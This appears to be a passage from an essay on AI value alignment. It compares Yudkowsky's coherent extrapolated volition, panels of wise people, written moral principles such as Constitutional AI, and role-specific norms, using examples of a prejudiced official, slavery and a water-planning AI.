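If learning from everyone would include too many people like the official, a designer could have the AI learn only from wise and kind people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people commonly think some individuals are wiser and kinder than others, but he strongly dislikes the idea of giving those individuals more weight. Programmers who define wisdom and kindness would indirectly take over the world, and letting people nominate themselves would not exclude the official, because he would nominate himself.

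The designer could instead ask the whole population to choose. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a town despise foreigners, and the town elects a panel of ten. Everyone has ten votes and thinks only people who share their attitude are wise. If the 60 agree on their candidates, all ten panel members will despise foreigners. A random draw would have given about six, so in this town, trying to choose wise people gives a common vice more influence.

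The result can be much better if people admire virtues they lack. Suppose 20 of the 60 despise foreigners but still think the nurse is wiser than they are. She then gets their votes as well as those of the 40, and beats the official by 60 to 40. This is quite realistic, since plenty of selfish people admire generosity and would trust a generous person to look after their children. A designer may therefore get better values by asking people whom they admire than by asking what they want.

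It still matters who judges what counts as wise. Defining wisdom as whatever people would choose if they were wiser is circular, much like Carlsmith's vote on voting systems. Yudkowsky thinks people can avoid this circularity by working in stages. They could ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those wiser versions of themselves to define it again. Each stage then starts from something definite. But the sequence may end far from where it began, and if the official were the first judge, it would begin with someone who sees nothing unwise about his contempt.

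Yudkowsky would let programmers try again if CEV failed badly, for example with an imaginary civilisation of the nicest 1% of people, but he would limit them to about three attempts in total. Choosing freely among three results would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), while choosing among sixteen would give them 4. He thinks programmers who need more than three attempts are incompetent, and that searching for a result that especially suited them would be gerrymandering. A panel of wise people raises the same worry, because a designer could keep replacing its members until their conclusions reflected her own views.

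### Written ideals

A designer might prefer to write down what is right. A rule against owning people would prohibit slavery in every row of the earlier table, even the one where all the free people support it and nobody counts the enslaved.

Yudkowsky is scathing about this approach. He says people who want to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles" never ask what would happen if they had the principles wrong, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, "I would get at least three Wrong". He supposes that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that a programmer conveys rough versions of the first ten. The AI would then disregard all the others. He mentions Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people safe from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty.

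This is a strong objection to making a list the AI's entire goal, but a weaker one to using a short list of prohibitions to limit an AI with other goals. If someone forgets to include music in a list of everything worth having, the result may be a world without music. A list of forbidden acts avoids this risk because it doesn't need to name the things worth having.

A mistaken prohibition can still do great harm. The free people in the slave-holding society might well have written that nobody may take another person's property, and meant their slaves. In an exchange printed with Yudkowsky's essay, a questioner felt uneasy that a majority under CEV might vote to disenfranchise everyone else, but couldn't say why. Yudkowsky suggested the problem was that CEV makes inalienable rights depend on a vote. He added that an AI can only learn about such rights from the people who believe in them, and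 asked whether the questioner would want some small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. The questioner replied that he wanted such rights to give people power only over themselves. His reply helps to distinguish a rule against owning people from a rule protecting slave property, because the first fits his description much better.

A written ideal can also lead further than its author intended, as "all men are created equal" eventually did. This is an advantage over the author's preferences, because later readers can hold a slave-owning author to what he wrote. But an AI has to interpret the words. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from the revisions. The paper doubts that models can learn to reason reliably about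 difficult moral questions just by imitating people and criticising themselves, and suggests adding formal systems that work out which arguments someone can consistently accept together.

Such a system would help to expose contradictions, but it might not choose between the positions that survive. Suppose a statement of ideals protects both property and personal freedom. Someone could consistently accept an argument for the slave-holder's property and against the slave's freedom, or the reverse argument, but not both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends keeping track of all the defensible positions, to avoid dogmatism. That is sensible for an AI that gives advice, but an AI that has to decide whether to return a runaway slave can act on only one of them.

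### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also proposes a narrower standard, under which an AI would follow norms suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy the preferences of one person or of humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake in how the AI behaves would negotiate and agree on those norms. There would be many AI systems, each with its own role and standards.

Suppose the province needs an AI to plan its water supply. If the designer asks the official which of two plans he prefers, he picks the one that leaves the foreigners out. If she asks him which plan supplies more homes, he can truthfully pick the other. He dislikes that plan but can still judge it by the standards of water engineering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that training methods tend to confuse these two kinds of judgement. If the designer kept them apart, she could learn a great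 deal from the official's expertise without learning what he wants to do with it.

For a general-purpose assistant, which has no single task to set its standards, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends the ideal of a good assistant, partly because an individual's own preferences may be morally unacceptable. People already hold one another to similar standards. A good secretary arranges the official's meetings and corrects his letters, but refuses to forge a report that the foreigners' wells are full.

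Role norms also reduce the danger Carlsmith describes. Ada and Ben could both use an AI that plans railways, because it would never have to decide between a flourishing society and a blissful illusion. No single system would push one person's values to their extreme. This depends on the systems staying within their roles, and it does not address what happens if one of them becomes powerful enough to ignore the others.

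The standards for a role can also be immoral. The slave-holding society would have had detailed standards for a good overseer, and an AI that met them all would have done terrible things. The requirement that everyone affected must agree is meant to prevent this, since the enslaved would never have accepted those standards. This safeguard depends heavily on who counts as having a stake. The people of the province could draw up otherwise admirable standards for their water engineers without consulting the foreigners, who would also be affected.
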